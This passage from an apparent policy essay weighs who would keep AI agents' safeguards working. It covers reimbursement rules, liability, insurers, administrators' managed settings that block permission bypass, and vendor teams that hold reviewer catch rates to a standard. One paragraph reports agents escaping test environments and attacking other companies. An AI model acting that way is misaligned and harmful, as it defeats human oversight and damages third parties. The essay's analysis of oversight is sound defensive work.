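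The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics says only that the rule was a key driver of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the rule without that caution. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objected that this kind of fraud had risen by 19 percent in 2025.

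Both figures can be right, because UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, whereas the evaluation counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, and many claims closed in 2025 therefore concern payments made before the rule. This delay also means the evaluation can't yet show whether investment scams have fallen. UK Finance also includes business and international payments, which the rule doesn't cover.

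Some criminals seem to have moved to payments outside the rule. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The evaluation estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that are reported late fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule is worth its cost, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

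The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that the prospect of a refund had made customers much less cautious. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms refunded 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, or £316 million. They rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, but they told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply. However, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, and the rest could hardly have become careless because of it.

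The rule seems to have led firms to interrupt different payments. Some firms said they used to question every payment above a set amount, and now base their checks on the type of scam and the customer's risk. Delays and warnings increased mainly for riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges. The evaluation found little evidence of serious harm to honest customers, but the evidence on delays is thin.

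The worked example suggests why liability would encourage better targeting. If an agent's vendor had to reimburse third parties for half their losses, the user and vendor's combined share of a $200,000 accident would rise from $25,000 to $112,500.

| Dollars per day | Loss avoided by user and vendor | Cost to them | Would they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmations, 50% caught** | 28.13 | 18.67 | Yes |
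| **Confirmations, 13.6% caught** | 7.65 | 18.67 | No |
| **Automatic reviewer, 89% caught** | 50.06 | 0.40 | Yes |

Liability would therefore protect only useful confirmations. But a bank transfer has a known amount, sender and recipient, whereas a lost homework database has no obvious price. Several companies may also have contributed to an agent's accident, as at PocketOS. Britain's fixed split avoids arguing over fault in each case, but it can leave out companies that could have helped prevent the loss. UK Finance complains that only the banks pay, even though most scams start online or over the phone.

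### Would an insurer insist on it?

An insurer that pays for an agent's accidents has a reason to ask how its customer prevents them. But many existing policies neither include nor exclude such accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by AIUC, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents may be in policies never designed for them. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if companies believe that ordinary policies fall short.

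Insurers are now explicitly covering some AI risks and excluding others. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the insurer CFC is among those adding AI cover to some policies. Since January 2026, a standard industry form has let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick describes exclusions spreading across several types of policy, which can leave a company with no single policy that covers everything. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, and found that some losses were covered, some were excluded and some were not addressed.

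Accidents have added to the pressure. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG and QBE were among the insurers reviewing their policies in August 2026, after AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. An insurer that responds by excluding agents from coverage no longer has a reason to care about their safeguards.

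Companies can also buy separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re, Armilla and others sell them with limits of $2 million to $50 million. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Tying coverage to a standard could give a vendor a financial reason to maintain its safeguards.

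It is unclear whether any insurer requires confirmations or logs as a condition of cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes only initial signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover. Insurers probably have more use for logs than for confirmations. After an accident, a customer may blame the agent's developer, and the developer may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access. A log helps settle whose policy should pay, even if it did nothing to prevent the harm.

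Insurance alone also doesn't give the user and vendor a reason to care about third parties' losses. In the original example, an insurer that covers only the user's and vendor's own losses can't afford a discount of more than $6.25 a day, which is too little to offset prompts that cost $18.67. The insurer would have more reason to defend the safeguard if the law made its customers pay for harm to others.

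Even then, insurers might withdraw when the risk became too large. They can handle many unrelated accidents, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. AIUC's study considers a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses. It compares the possible aftermath to what happened after September 2001, when insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in.

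### The customer's own administrators

A company whose staff use agents can lose far more than the employee who approves a bad command. Several vendors therefore let administrators overrule their staff. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes settings that an organisation installs on every developer's machine and that override the developer's own. A sample policy from Anthropic turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore employees' own permission rules. Ignoring those rules matters because so many users write ones that allow almost anything. An organisation can also require approval for actions in a connected service, and Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code won't approve these automatically even in bypass mode.

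Other vendors offer similar controls. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to stop GitHub's coding agent from skipping permission prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). The agent applies the setting automatically for everyone licensed through the company's account. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a settings file for its agent that users can't modify.

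The administrator has no deadline on the task but may still want staff to work fast, since the company probably bought the agent to get more done. Employees can complain about prompts every day, while the outsiders whose data is at risk don't know the prompts exist. An administrator who forbids bypass mode gets blamed for slower work and rarely gets credit for preventing accidents. A small firm may have no separate administrator. Grigorev, for example, set the rules for his own agent.

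Administrators also see only part of what happens. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* points out that Anthropic's compliance interface doesn't record every command or file access in Claude Code, so an administrator may need to combine logs from several sources. Even complete logs would show only that an employee approved an action, not whether they had read it.

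Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether employees catch them. An employee who misses them could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. They also recommend dropping targets that reward output alone, since careful checking makes such targets harder to meet. But they warn that testing employees with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

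### Separating the jobs inside the vendor

The same paper argues that people who oversee an agent should have the skill to do it, want to do it well and earn some reward for it. Its advice concerns organisations that use agents, but the reasoning also applies to the vendor's staff. A product manager whose bonus depends on daily use shouldn't decide whether to weaken a confirmation. The product team could propose the change, and a team with no stake in usage or revenue could decide.

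That team would need a standard that doesn't shift under pressure before a launch. The vendor might require its automatic reviewer to catch at least 85 percent of planted dangerous commands and to block no more than 1 percent of harmless ones, so that it can't pass by blocking everything. The test also has to include enough commands to show whether the reviewer meets the standard. If the reviewer catches 89 percent of 1,000 dangerous commands, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so it clearly meets the 85 percent requirement. With only 50 commands, the margin is about 9 points, and the true rate could still be below 85 percent.

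If the vendor publishes the minimum, outsiders can notice when the vendor misses or lowers it. But British experience suggests that publication alone has little effect. The payments regulator began publishing firms' scam figures a year before it made refunds compulsory. Firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the firms with poor results. Missing a published minimum therefore needs to have a consequence, such as automatically restoring the previous version of the safeguard when the new one falls short.

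Anthropic has published catch rates for its reviewer, and OpenAI has promised to block launches over behaviour problems. Both are useful, but the catch rates apply only to the version tested, and OpenAI's promise leaves room for argument because it doesn't include a number. It is unclear whether any vendor of agents combines a published minimum with a separate team that can refuse a change.

Such a team would still answer to the same chief executive. The Gujarat results suggest that it matters who controls the team's budget and promotions. A vendor could let its board control both, although the board also wants the company to make money.

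| Candidate | What it gains from a working safeguard | What it can see | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned auditor** | Higher pay for accurate reports | The catch rate in its own tests | Nothing, unless a regulator acts on its reports |
| **Vendor liable to third parties** | Fewer refunds | Claims and its own records | Changes to its own product |
| **Insurer** | Fewer claims, if it covers agents | What the customer discloses, and any logs | Premiums, conditions and exclusions |
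| **Customer's administrator** | Safer company data and less legal risk | Settings and part of the agents' activity | Limits on the staff's agents |
| **Separate team at the vendor** | Rewards tied to the catch rate | Test results and usage data | A veto, unless executives overrule it |
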